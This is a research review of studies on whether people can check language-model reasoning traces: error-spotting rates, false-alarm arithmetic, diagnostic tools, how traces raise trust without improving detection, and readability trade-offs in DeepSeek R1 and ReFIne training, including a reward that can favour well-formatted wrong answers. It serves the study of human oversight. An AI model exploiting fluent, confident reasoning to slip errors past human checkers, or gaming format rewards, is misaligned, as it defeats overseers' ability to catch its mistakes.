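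Before the main study, Yeadon and colleagues agreed on a rule for how to treat exploration, but the exact faulty step was still hard to identify. Physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated all of them independently. Where both the physicist and the models named a faulty step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for a random choice of step. The lead author made the final decision on 42 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that reached the right answer with an error in the reasoning. Those 24 solutions matter most to a safety team, and their labels depend heavily on one person's judgement.

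Yeadon and colleagues also asked the trial's annotators to rate how coherent each solution was. The annotators gave the same rating in 92% of cases, so the question provided almost no information and the researchers dropped it from the main study. Readers' sense of whether an argument is coherent apparently does little to help them tell one solution from another.

Confirming suspicious steps that software has found may be easier for people than finding them. For *ARBOR* (2026), four language-technology researchers checked steps that software had flagged in long traces, looking at each flagged step and the steps around it. They could answer "undecided". They reached a decision on 176 cases and confirmed 110 of them. The other 66 may be the software's mistakes, but some may be real failures that the researchers could have recognized only by reading an earlier part of the trace.

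One of the four annotators also judged 45 steps that restated something from earlier in the trace. This annotator counted as repetition 16 of the 25 steps that restated the model's own results, but only 5 of the 20 that restated the puzzle's starting information. A person may find it helpful to be reminded of the puzzle's clues. A program that measures repetition by matching content would treat both kinds of restatement alike.

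If experts agree only about half the time on exactly which step is wrong, a participant in an error-finding experiment may disagree with the answer key and still be right. Lim and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by using explanations with known errors. But as Yeadon and colleagues point out, an inserted error may not resemble the mistakes models make.

### The arithmetic of length

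Results from traces of four steps can't simply carry over to traces of hundreds, partly because longer traces take more time to read. If a token is roughly three-quarters of a word and a person reads 240 words a minute, the average trace in the collection by He and colleagues, at about 3,300 words, takes about 14 minutes to read. The mathematics samples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 averaged 6,094 tokens, or about 4,600 words, which would take about 19 minutes.

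Those figures are for reading at the speed of ordinary prose, without checking anything. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the students who read plain text took 65 seconds to check four to seven steps, or about 12 seconds a step. At that pace, 100 steps would take 20 minutes, and the average QwQ-32B trace on an AIME problem, with 456 steps, would take an hour and a half. This estimate could be too low, because competition mathematics is harder to check than grade-school arithmetic, or too high, because many steps in a raw trace are remarks such as "Let me check that again" that need no checking. By comparison, OpenAI gave people 45 seconds per solution in one of its checking experiments.

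Length also gives the reader more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose that a reader wrongly objects to a fraction f of correct steps, and that each judgement is independent of the others. The chance that a correct trace of n steps passes without a single false alarm is

$$P = (1 - f)^n$$

The table applies a false-alarm rate of 2% per step to longer traces. This rate is a reasonable starting point because it gives 7.8% over four steps, almost exactly what Lim and colleagues found for plain text.

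| Steps checked | Correct traces that pass untouched | Expected false alarms per trace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 0.1 |
| 16 | 72% | 0.3 |
| 90 | 16% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 13% | 2.0 |
| 456 | 0.01% | 9.1 |

The 90-step row matches the number of checkable claims in an average trace from the set of 13. A reader who accepts 98% of correct steps would still object to at least one step in five out of six error-free traces of that length.

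False alarms also make the real errors harder to pick out. Suppose a trace of 100 steps contains one error and the reader has an 87.5% chance of catching it, the rate for plain text in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. The reader will also raise about two false alarms. On average, only three in ten of the reader's objections will be correct, and someone has to recheck all of them to find out which.

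The 2% is only illustrative because it comes from two responses out of 26. That result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 25% per short explanation. At the low end, nearly 80% of correct 100-step traces would raise no false alarm, while at the high end fewer than one in a thousand would. Predicting the rate precisely for long traces would require many more responses to correct explanations than either experiment collected.

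The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A reader who misunderstands one early step may object to every later step that uses it. When false alarms cluster in this way, more traces have none, even if the average number per trace stays the same. Fatigue has the opposite effect, since a reader is likely to make more mistakes on the fourth page than on the first.

A second checker could reduce false alarms. Suppose two people each have a 2% false-alarm rate per step, their mistakes are independent, and an objection counts only when both make it. Then 96% of correct 100-step traces pass, but the chance of catching a real error falls from 87.5% to about 77%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because different people tend to misjudge the same steps. For example, both readers could easily be confused by the unstated inference in line 4 of the minibus trace.

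A reader can also check fewer steps by looking only at those that support the final answer. Lee and colleagues found that most wrong steps are not among these. But the reader first has to identify the supporting steps, and the people surveyed for *When the Chain Breaks* said they could not do this.

### Software that points to suspicious steps

*When the Chain Breaks* describes ReasonDiag, a tool that tries to find errors in a reasoning trace. It splits the trace into sentences and uses a language model to link each claim to its premises. Then it searches the web for evidence on factual claims and translates logical steps into formulas that a solver can test. The display shows wrong steps in red, with arcs leading to the later steps that depend on them.

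On the 13 traces marked sentence by sentence, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. GPT-5, given a simple instruction to judge each sentence, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right. ReasonDiag's designers accepted more false alarms to catch more errors, arguing that a person can dismiss a wrong flag faster than they can search a whole trace for a missed error. That is reasonable when there are few flags, but on one trace with 154 checkable statements, about 19 of every 20 flags were wrong.

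Earlier mistakes by the software caused 44% of its false alarms. Once it had misjudged an important step, it also flagged steps that relied on that step. This clustering makes it a poor assumption that errors are independent, but it also lets the user dismiss a whole group of flags by checking the step where they started.

Sixteen people from one university then tried the tool on two traces. A mathematics undergraduate followed the red links backwards from the answer in a 97-step trace about a subtraction problem, and found that the model had not reduced the thousands digit when it should have borrowed one from it. The other trace was R1's answer to a question about baseball statistics from 1977. A doctoral student noticed that R1 had introduced a figure with the words "but I'm not sure" and later used it as an established fact without any new evidence, so a person who checked only the last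 part of the trace would have seen no sign of doubt.

Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps. The paper concludes that the tool helps users more than plain text does, but no one in the test checked a trace as plain text, and the ratings measure what people thought of the tool, not how many errors they found. Such ratings deserve little weight, because participants in the study by Lim and colleagues preferred formats that served them worse. One participant who used the tool said that finding the root cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning" after the tool had located the error.

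### Length, disorder or difficulty?

None of these studies counted the errors people found in versions of a trace that made the same argument but differed in length or orderliness. Zhou and colleagues came closest, since their four versions presented the same steps, but all four were short and orderly, with no abandoned approaches. Felder and colleagues used real traces and varied only the display, but they measured comprehension instead of error detection. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote each format separately, so the explanations also differed in wording and detail.

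Comparing how well people check short and long traces wouldn't show whether length itself makes errors harder to find, because models write more when a problem is hard. He et al. had this problem when they tested language models as checkers. Models that did well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens did markedly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000. The length may have caused the drop, or the longer traces may have contained harder mathematics and subtler mistakes.

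The remedy depends on why readers miss errors. If the trace is too long, developers could train models to stop after checking a settled result twice. If the connections between steps are unclear, a long trace that refers clearly back to its premises might be easier to check than a short one that doesn't. If the mathematics is beyond the reader, tidying the text will make it more pleasant to read but won't make the errors easier to find.

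Shortening a trace can also remove something a reader needs. Deleting two of R1's three repeated checks in the robe problem would leave the argument intact. In a longer trace, though, a similar passage might be the only place near the end where the model restates a number from the first page.

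## Does reading the trace help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

The evidence that reading a trace helps people tell right answers from wrong ones is weak. In a small experiment, people who read R1's traces accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answers, but they rejected no more of the wrong ones. In a much larger experiment, people who read full traces solved fewer problems than people who saw answers alone, though the two groups used different models. There is better evidence that visible reasoning makes people trust a model more.

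### Judging R1's answers to exam questions

The most direct test is by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They had R1 answer hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw R1's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

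Palod and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to five groups of 25. One group saw only the question and R1's answer. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, an argument by DeepSeek-V3 that the answer was right, and DeepSeek-V3's arguments both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
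|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.9% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 44.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 47.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% |

The last column follows from the other two. Half of the answers were right, so the share of correct judgements is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected:

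$$\text{wrong answers rejected} = 2 \times \text{correct judgements} - \text{right answers accepted}$$

By this calculation, people rejected 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8% of wrong answers when they saw the full trace and 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7% when they saw the answer alone. The paper also reports acceptance rates directly, and its figures differ slightly. People who read traces accepted 54.0% of wrong answers, and those who saw only answers accepted 54.2%. All or nearly all of the gain from the traces therefore came from accepting more right answers.

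### Do traces only persuade?

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. This describes the one-sided arguments well, since people who read them accepted more right answers and more wrong answers than the answer-only group did.

If the traces had only persuaded people, acceptance of wrong answers should have risen too, but it barely changed. People who read traces judged as many answers correctly as people who read arguments for and against, which the paper recommends as the informative format. On these figures, the traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, though not by much.

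The sample is too small to establish whether reading the trace helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group made about 200 judgements, half of them about wrong answers. If every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the trace's effect on accuracy would run from about −3 to +17 percentage points. The interval would be roughly +2 to +28 points for acceptance of right answers, and about 14 points either side of zero for acceptance of wrong answers. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made eight judgements and everyone saw four of the same problems. The paper's significance tests compare each group only with the one that read arguments for and against, so they don't compare the trace with the answer alone. Traces may well make people somewhat more likely to accept wrong answers, and this study would have missed that effect.

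Even on the favourable interpretation, the traces did little to help people catch mistakes. Of the answers that people accepted after reading a trace, 42% were wrong. Participants also had little time. The study was meant to take about 20 minutes, or two and a half minutes per problem, including the questions about confidence and trust. An average trace in the collection by He and colleagues would take 14 minutes to read, so participants probably skimmed the longer ones.

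The people who benefited from the trace were those who said in advance that they couldn't solve the problem. Their correct judgements rose from 46.7% with the answer alone to 58.9% with the trace. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, the figure fell from 80.0% to 63.6%, but this comparison covers only a small part of the responses, so the drop may be due to chance.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they felt the trace had helped them. After each judgement, they said whether the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they said yes, they had accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they said no, the figures were 36% and 67%. Some people may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its answer. But confusion may also have helped them reject wrong answers, since slightly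 more than half of the answers with traces they called unhelpful were wrong.

### Solving problems with a model's help

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of a different task. The 559 participants answered ten logical reasoning problems like those on the LSAT, and had to consult a chatbot at least once on each before choosing their own answer. The researchers had selected problems on which the models scored five out of ten, so copying the chatbot would have earned about half marks.

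One group saw only the model's answers, another saw full traces, and the third saw the answers with short summaries of the reasoning. At the end, participants estimated how many problems they had solved.

| Group | Model | Problems solved | Participants' estimate | Trust in the model (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | GPT-5 | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Full trace | gpt-oss-20b | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |
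| Summary and answer | GPT-5 | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |

The full-trace group solved significantly fewer problems than either of the others. All three groups greatly overestimated their scores, and the full-trace group was furthest off, by 2.4 problems compared with 1.7 for the answer-only group. These two groups gave almost identical estimates of their scores, and their average confidence in individual answers was also almost identical, at about 81 out of 100. The full-trace group was further off because its members scored lower without noticing, although Fernandes and colleagues describe the result as traces inflating people's view of their own performance.

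The lower score may be due to a difference between models rather than to the traces. GPT-5 doesn't show its full trace, so Fernandes and colleagues used a much smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full-trace group. They chose problems on which both models got the same score, but the models could still have made different mistakes or given different explanations. Participants could also ask as many follow-up questions as they liked, and GPT-5 may have given better replies.

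The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the model's final answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have helped people by giving them time to think first, so the true harm could be greater than they measured. That is reasonable, but anyone who didn't press the button answered without seeing the model's final answer. The argument also doesn't account for the difference between the models.

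The comparison between summaries and answers alone is much easier to interpret, because both groups used GPT-5. The summaries did not significantly change how many problems people solved, but they raised trust. This result matters more for everyday use than the one for full traces, since most commercial products show summaries.

Participants' comments suggest why the extra text didn't help. About 35% of the full-trace group used the model as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out an answer before comparing it with the model's reasoning. One participant called the full traces "so incredibly long" that reading them properly would take too much time, and another asked the model to "dumb it down".

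People were also poor judges of how they had done relative to others. In every group, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was about 0.1 or lower, even though Fernandes and colleagues had promised the two trace groups extra pay for accurate estimates. People who said they planned and monitored their thinking more carefully overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

### A study where explanations helped

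Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) got a much more encouraging result with the same kind of problem in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, along with GPT-5's answers, six of which were right. The 20 people who also saw GPT-5's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for the 20 who saw only its answers. Explanations written by human experts raised the figure only to 55.5%.

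GPT-5's explanations helped people with both right and wrong answers, though these explanations were written for a reader and were not raw traces. People agreed with the model's right answers 89.2% of the time with explanations and 62.5% without. When the model was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time with explanations and 27.5% without.

This result is hard to reconcile with Fernandes and colleagues' finding that summaries made no difference. One possible reason is that their answer-only group already did better than the model alone, while Cohen and colleagues' answer-only group did worse than the model and so had more room to improve. Another is that Fernandes and colleagues let people question the chatbot, which may have made up for the missing summary. Groups of 20 are also small, and Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy as for recovery from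 the model's errors, probably because of a copying mistake. Even so, a 24-point difference is large enough to be evidence against the general claim that explanations only persuade.

Explanations did not help in their other two experiments, which used visual puzzles where people worked out the missing panel in a pattern. In one of these, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the model's answer, and after seeing an explanation as well. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and adding the explanation left it about the same, at 48.8%. The explanation did raise their confidence, which on a five-point scale was 3.66 alone, 3.61 with the answer and 3.81 with the explanation as well.

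The difference between the tasks may come from how easily a reader can test the explanation. An LSAT question is a short passage of text, so a reader can check each claim in the explanation against the passage. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check against the pattern.

### Why confidence can rise without accuracy

Psychologists have found that when a text is easy to read, people often take that as a sign that they understand it. Fernandes and colleagues use this idea, called processing fluency, to explain their results. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right, so ease of reading is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

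Suppose a reader accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A smooth explanation then leads the reader to accept half of the answers they would have rejected, right or wrong. The reader now accepts 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are wrong, the share of correct judgements falls from 60% to 55%, even though the reader believes the model more often.

If only one answer in ten is wrong, the same persuasion raises the share of correct judgements from 60% to 75%. Experiments in which a model is wrong half the time therefore make trust look more harmful than it would be with a model that is usually right. But the reader in this example now misses 70% of the wrong answers, which are the ones a safety team needs to catch.

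Tone alone can change whether people accept an answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people each read six answers to factual questions, with step-by-step rationales. They accepted 96% of answers when the rationale ended with a sentence expressing confidence, 84% when it ended with one expressing doubt, and 91% when it ended with neither.

Sun and colleagues also put errors into half of the rationales, which lowered acceptance from 94% to 86%. A sentence about confidence therefore affected acceptance at least as much as a mistake in the reasoning. The errors didn't change the answers, though. In one example, the flawed rationale places Miami in California but still correctly concludes that Miami is not on the American West Coast, so anyone who accepted the answer was right to do so. The experiment shows that people respond to bad reasoning, but it doesn't show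 whether they can use it to detect wrong answers.

Visible reasoning can also lead people to discount what they know themselves. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to play hiring managers. In the second half of the task, participants could see a candidate's rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI could not. Participants decided, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. Their final decision agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when its reasoning was hidden, 81.3% when they saw a short version and 81.7% when they saw a long one.

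As a result, people benefited less from the extra information. The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when the reasoning was hidden, 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 points with the long one. These differences are modest, but the sample was large and Chen and colleagues had registered their plan in advance. When people had no information that the AI lacked, agreeing with it more often made them slightly more accurate, because the AI was better at the task than they were.

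Fluency explains the effect of raw traces less convincingly. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants found 56.5% of traces helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, compared with 83.0% of one-sided arguments, yet they accepted right answers about equally often with either. Summaries are easier to read than traces, but people accepted fewer answers after reading summaries. Perhaps the visible effort impressed people. In a trace that Palod and colleagues reproduce, R1 solves an integral with a shortcut and goes back three times to check that the shortcut applies. This looks diligent, but models also repeat checks in traces that end in wrong answers.

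To find out why people overestimated their scores, Fernandes and colleagues compared participants' ratings of how much they enjoyed the chatbot (how interesting and exciting they found it) with their ratings of how much they trusted it. Enjoyment predicted how much people overestimated their scores, but trust did not after accounting for enjoyment. They suggest that people take a pleasant exchange as evidence that they are doing well. But participants gave these ratings after finishing the problems, so those who believed they had done well may have rated the chatbot more kindly. A better test would present the same reasoning in smooth and clumsy wording, at the same length, for both right and wrong answers.

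People's preferences are unlikely to correct the problem. Lim and colleagues found that people could have high trust in the formats they preferred but little willingness to verify.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Adding the case against an answer can make an explanation less persuasive. In the study by Palod and colleagues, only the group that read both sides rejected more than half of the wrong answers. That group also accepted somewhat more right answers than the group that saw only the answers.

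The evidence for showing people both sides is stronger than the evidence for showing them traces, but it is still weak. People who read both sides did significantly better than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), but this was one of 15 comparisons, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance. People who read both sides also accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read traces (46.9% against 54.0%), but that difference was not significant. False trust, the term Palod and colleagues use for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 47.3% with the answer alone and lower in all four other groups (40.9% to 43.9%), although the paper says that only showing both sides lowered it.

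The case against a right answer can consist only of hypothetical mistakes. For the integral that R1 solved correctly, DeepSeek-V3 listed mistakes that someone could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for part of the calculation, without attributing any of them to R1. A reader who can't do the calculation can't easily tell a hypothetical mistake from a real one.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared one-sided explanations with explanations for and against factual claims. Seeing both sides made people more accurate when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. Readers of a one-sided explanation can adopt its conclusion, while readers of both sides have to choose between them. Overall, people were not significantly more accurate with two-sided explanations than with retrieved passages of text. When asked to argue for opposite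 verdicts, ChatGPT sometimes reached the same one both times.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) also gave some participants in an experiment a model's arguments for both possible answers. It found no evidence that people who interacted with the model were more accurate than the model alone. Two-sided arguments therefore make the most sense when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

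### Which steps influenced which

Readers often want to know why a model gave an answer, as well as whether the answer is right. To learn why from a trace, they have to recognise which earlier sentences affected later ones. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) found that people are very bad at this.

The researchers used traces from R1 and Qwen3-32B for 15 grade-school mathematics problems. To test whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, left everything else in place and had the model generate the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. The model always picked its most likely next token, so random variation could not cause the change.

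They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. It also showed what the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing. Participants identified the influential sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

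One question used a problem about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." When the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" was deleted, the model began to plan its approach instead of restating the facts. Deleting the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, an obvious choice, changed nothing, presumably because the problem already stated that length.

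Readers often agreed on a wrong answer. On half of the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only about 40% of the time. Readers evidently share an idea of how the text fits together that often differs from how the model uses the text.

The result does not show that people misunderstand the argument in a trace. Suppose a trace states twice that 47 pupils are going on the trip, then divides 47 by 12. Deleting either statement would probably leave the division unchanged, so neither would count as an influence under this test. A reader who says the division depends on the number of pupils is still right about the logic, which is what matters for checking the argument. The test also measures only the effect on one later sentence, and a change in that sentence may not change the final answer.

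People scored higher with R1's traces, at 37.8%, than with Qwen3's, at 20.9%, which is below chance. Levy and colleagues did not establish why. There were only about 25 questions per model, so a few unusual sentences could account for much of the difference. But the below-chance score suggests that readers were following a plausible but mistaken rule, such as choosing the sentence with the most similar content.

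## What does training on more readable traces cost in accuracy?

The closest thing to a fair test, which used small models, found a loss of up to 12 percentage points on hard competition mathematics and little or no loss on some easier tests. DeepSeek's R1, the best-known model trained to write more readable traces, beats R1-Zero on most benchmarks. But DeepSeek changed so much else between the two models that we can't tell from their scores how training for readability affected accuracy.

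### How DeepSeek made R1's traces readable

DeepSeek started by gathering thousands of reasoning problems and having R1-Zero attempt each one several times, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The researchers kept attempts that had a correct final answer and a readable format, and used software to reject traces that were repetitive or mixed languages.

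People then rewrote some of the surviving traces in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek gave these to a language model as examples for rewriting more traces, and had people check the results for quality and consistency. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, tidied the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question. Because R1-Zero had given users only a bare answer, DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short solution from each trace, with instructions not to add reasoning that the trace lacked.

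The automatic filters checked only the answer and the format, so a faulty argument that reached the right answer could pass. The minibus trace would have passed. Rewriting might turn its false line into "Now I need the multiples of 15 up to 100, and I can see there are 7 of them," which is easier to read but still wrong. Someone reviewing the rewritten text for quality might not recount the multiples.

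DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on these examples to produce an intermediate model called Dev1. It then trained Dev1 with reinforcement learning, adding the language consistency reward, to produce Dev2. DeepSeek used Dev2 to generate a much larger set of traces, kept those with correct answers, and removed the hard-to-read ones with the filters described earlier. About 600,000 reasoning samples remained, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples on other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions.

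For Dev3, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on all 800,000 samples, so Dev3 learned from Dev2 only by imitating its output. A final round of reinforcement learning produced R1. In that round DeepSeek made the model's sampling less random, because the earlier setting led to incoherent text.

DeepSeek says its motive for the cold start was "primarily product-driven". It argues that users find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning resembles first-person thought. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. DeepSeek also concedes that this style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users", which is a reasonable worry because visible reasoning readily raises trust.

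A style meant to engage users can differ from one meant to help a checker. For everyday requests, DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting such as markdown. Short paragraphs probably help both users and checkers, but this style leaves out headings and numbered steps, which would probably help a checker trace a number back to its source.

### R1's scores at each stage

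*DeepSeek-R1* reports 21 benchmark scores for each model in the sequence, and the table shows eight of them. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, and LiveCodeBench and Codeforces are programming tests. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval measures how often a language model acting as judge prefers the tested model's response to a rival response.

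| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
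| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

In competition mathematics, Dev1 scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME and 30 points lower on CNMO. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the cold-start set. Programming scores rose at the same stage. Accuracy on medium-difficulty LiveCodeBench problems was 58.8% for R1-Zero, 73.3% for Dev1 and 83.5% for R1.

By the end, R1 scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, which is about half a problem out of 30. It still scored 9.3 points lower on CNMO and 4.3 points lower on GPQA. How much accuracy R1 appears to have lost by being more readable, if any, therefore depends on which benchmark is quoted.

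Neither conclusion follows, because the models differ in much more than the style of their traces. Dev1 had only been fine-tuned, on thousands of examples, while R1-Zero had finished its reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek had fine-tuned its base model on the same number of raw R1-Zero traces, that model might have scored as badly as Dev1. Without such a model for comparison, the 19-point drop on AIME can't be attributed to the rewriting.

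The later stages have the same problem. R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 GPU hours and R1's took 41,000, not counting preparation of the fine-tuning data. DeepSeek also doubled R1-Zero's length limit late in training, while R1's first round of reinforcement learning kept to the original 32,768 tokens. R1 may score lower than R1-Zero on CNMO because it had less practice with long attempts. On the other hand, the 800,000 samples covered material that R1-Zero never trained on, which could have offset a real loss of accuracy.

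DeepSeek didn't measure how readable the traces were at each stage, either. For AlpacaEval, it gave the judging model only the final summary of each response, so the large rise there doesn't measure the readability of the traces. R1-Zero's summaries were bare answers, which is probably why they lost. R1 shows that a model can write in a conversational style and still score at or near the top of its generation, but we don't know how much higher it might have scored without that style.

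### The traces that taught best were the hardest to read

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied the trade-off more directly in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. They trained the same model on different kinds of trace for questions about events that overlap in time, and asked people to rate each kind. In a typical question, the model is given a person's jobs with their dates and has to name another employer the person worked for while at a given company.

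They fine-tuned four small models, with between one and eight billion parameters, on four kinds of trace:

- traces written by DeepSeek-R1
- summaries of those traces, in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of R1's answers, also by GPT-4o-mini
- two-sentence traces from a simple program, which name the time relation in the question and quote the relevant fact.

R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, all but Qwen3-8B. The program's two-sentence traces gave the lowest.

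Bhambri and colleagues then recruited 100 people in the United States and showed each five questions with answers and one kind of trace. Participants rated the traces on five-point scales. The table shows their average rating across six statements about how easy the reasoning was to follow, and their average across three questions about mental demand, effort and frustration.

| Kind of trace | Easy to follow (higher is better) | Cognitive load (lower is better) |
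|---|---|---|
| R1's trace | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Summary of R1's trace | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Explanation of R1's answer | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Two-sentence trace | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The exact figures for R1's traces were 3.39 and 4.59. People found the traces tiring but not unintelligible, since 3.39 is still above the middle of the scale. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), a shorter account of the same experiment, reports significant differences between R1's traces and the two-sentence ones on every dimension it tested.

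The two-sentence traces differ from R1's in length and content as well as readability, so this comparison doesn't show that readable traces make worse training material. Another part of the experiment suggests that readability wasn't the main factor. Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on two-sentence traces that named the wrong relation and quoted the wrong fact, followed by the right answer. These traces are as short and as easy to read as the correct ones.

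| Model | Accuracy after training on answers alone | With correct two-sentence traces | With incorrect two-sentence traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

The two smaller models did worse with correct traces than with either incorrect traces or none. If readability had caused this, the incorrect traces should have hurt them about as much. The correct traces may have taught these models to rely on a step they couldn't do. After training on correct traces, they named the right time relation less than half of the time. The largest of the three models lost less than a point with correct traces.

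For example, one question asks who else employed Stine Bosse while she worked for TDC, from 2004 to 2006. The two-sentence trace gives the relation as "during" and quotes two facts, that she worked for Tryg and for Alka from 2002 to 2011. R1's trace is longer because it goes through all nine other employers on the list, rules out seven by their dates, and then discusses whether two names are acceptable when the question calls for one.

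A reader can confirm the two quoted facts in seconds, but has to go through the whole list to find out whether the short trace missed an employer. R1's trace shows that work. Participants nevertheless gave the two-sentence traces 4.72 for having no major gaps and R1's traces 3.33. A trace can seem complete because it is short enough to take in at once. Nobody in the study had to find a mistake, so the ratings don't show which kind of trace is easier to check.

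The experiment has other limits. The answers were in the text of the questions, so R1's traces ran to a few hundred words instead of the thousands it writes for competition mathematics. The models learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The result is about which traces are good training data for a small model, which is a different problem from getting a large model to write more clearly.

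### Structured traces against plain ones

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined that problem more directly in *ReFIne*, with a comparison that DeepSeek's table lacks. They trained two versions of each Qwen3 model (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on the same amount of data, one to write structured traces and the other to write ordinary ones.

A ReFIne trace has labelled sections. The model restates the problem, lists the facts it will use and sets out a plan. It then works through the problem, referring back to those sections by name. If it changes approach, it is supposed to explain what was wrong with the previous one. After the answer, it assesses its own reasoning and gives a confidence score from 0 to 10.

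The models first learned this format from about 8,000 examples with right answers. GRPO on 2,000 further problems followed, with a reward that gives equal weight to four things:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{sections}} + r_{\text{references}} + r_{\text{confidence}}\right)$$

The first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is 1 if every section appears once and in order. The third increases by 1/3 for each of the three opening sections the model names in its working. The last is 1 − (p − c)², where p is the stated confidence divided by 10 and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't. The plain version was rewarded only for right answers.

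This reward can score a well-formatted wrong answer above a poorly formatted right one. Suppose one attempt gets the right answer with a confidence of 8, but puts a section in the wrong place and never refers to the opening sections. It scores (1 + 0 + 0 + 0.96) / 4 = 0.49. Another attempt gets a wrong answer with a confidence of 2 but meets both format requirements, so it scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.96) / 4 = 0.74. GRPO would then reinforce the wrong attempt over the right one. This conflict fades as the model learns to follow the format, because a reward that every attempt earns gives none of them an advantage. The trained models put their sections in order more than 99.7% of the time.

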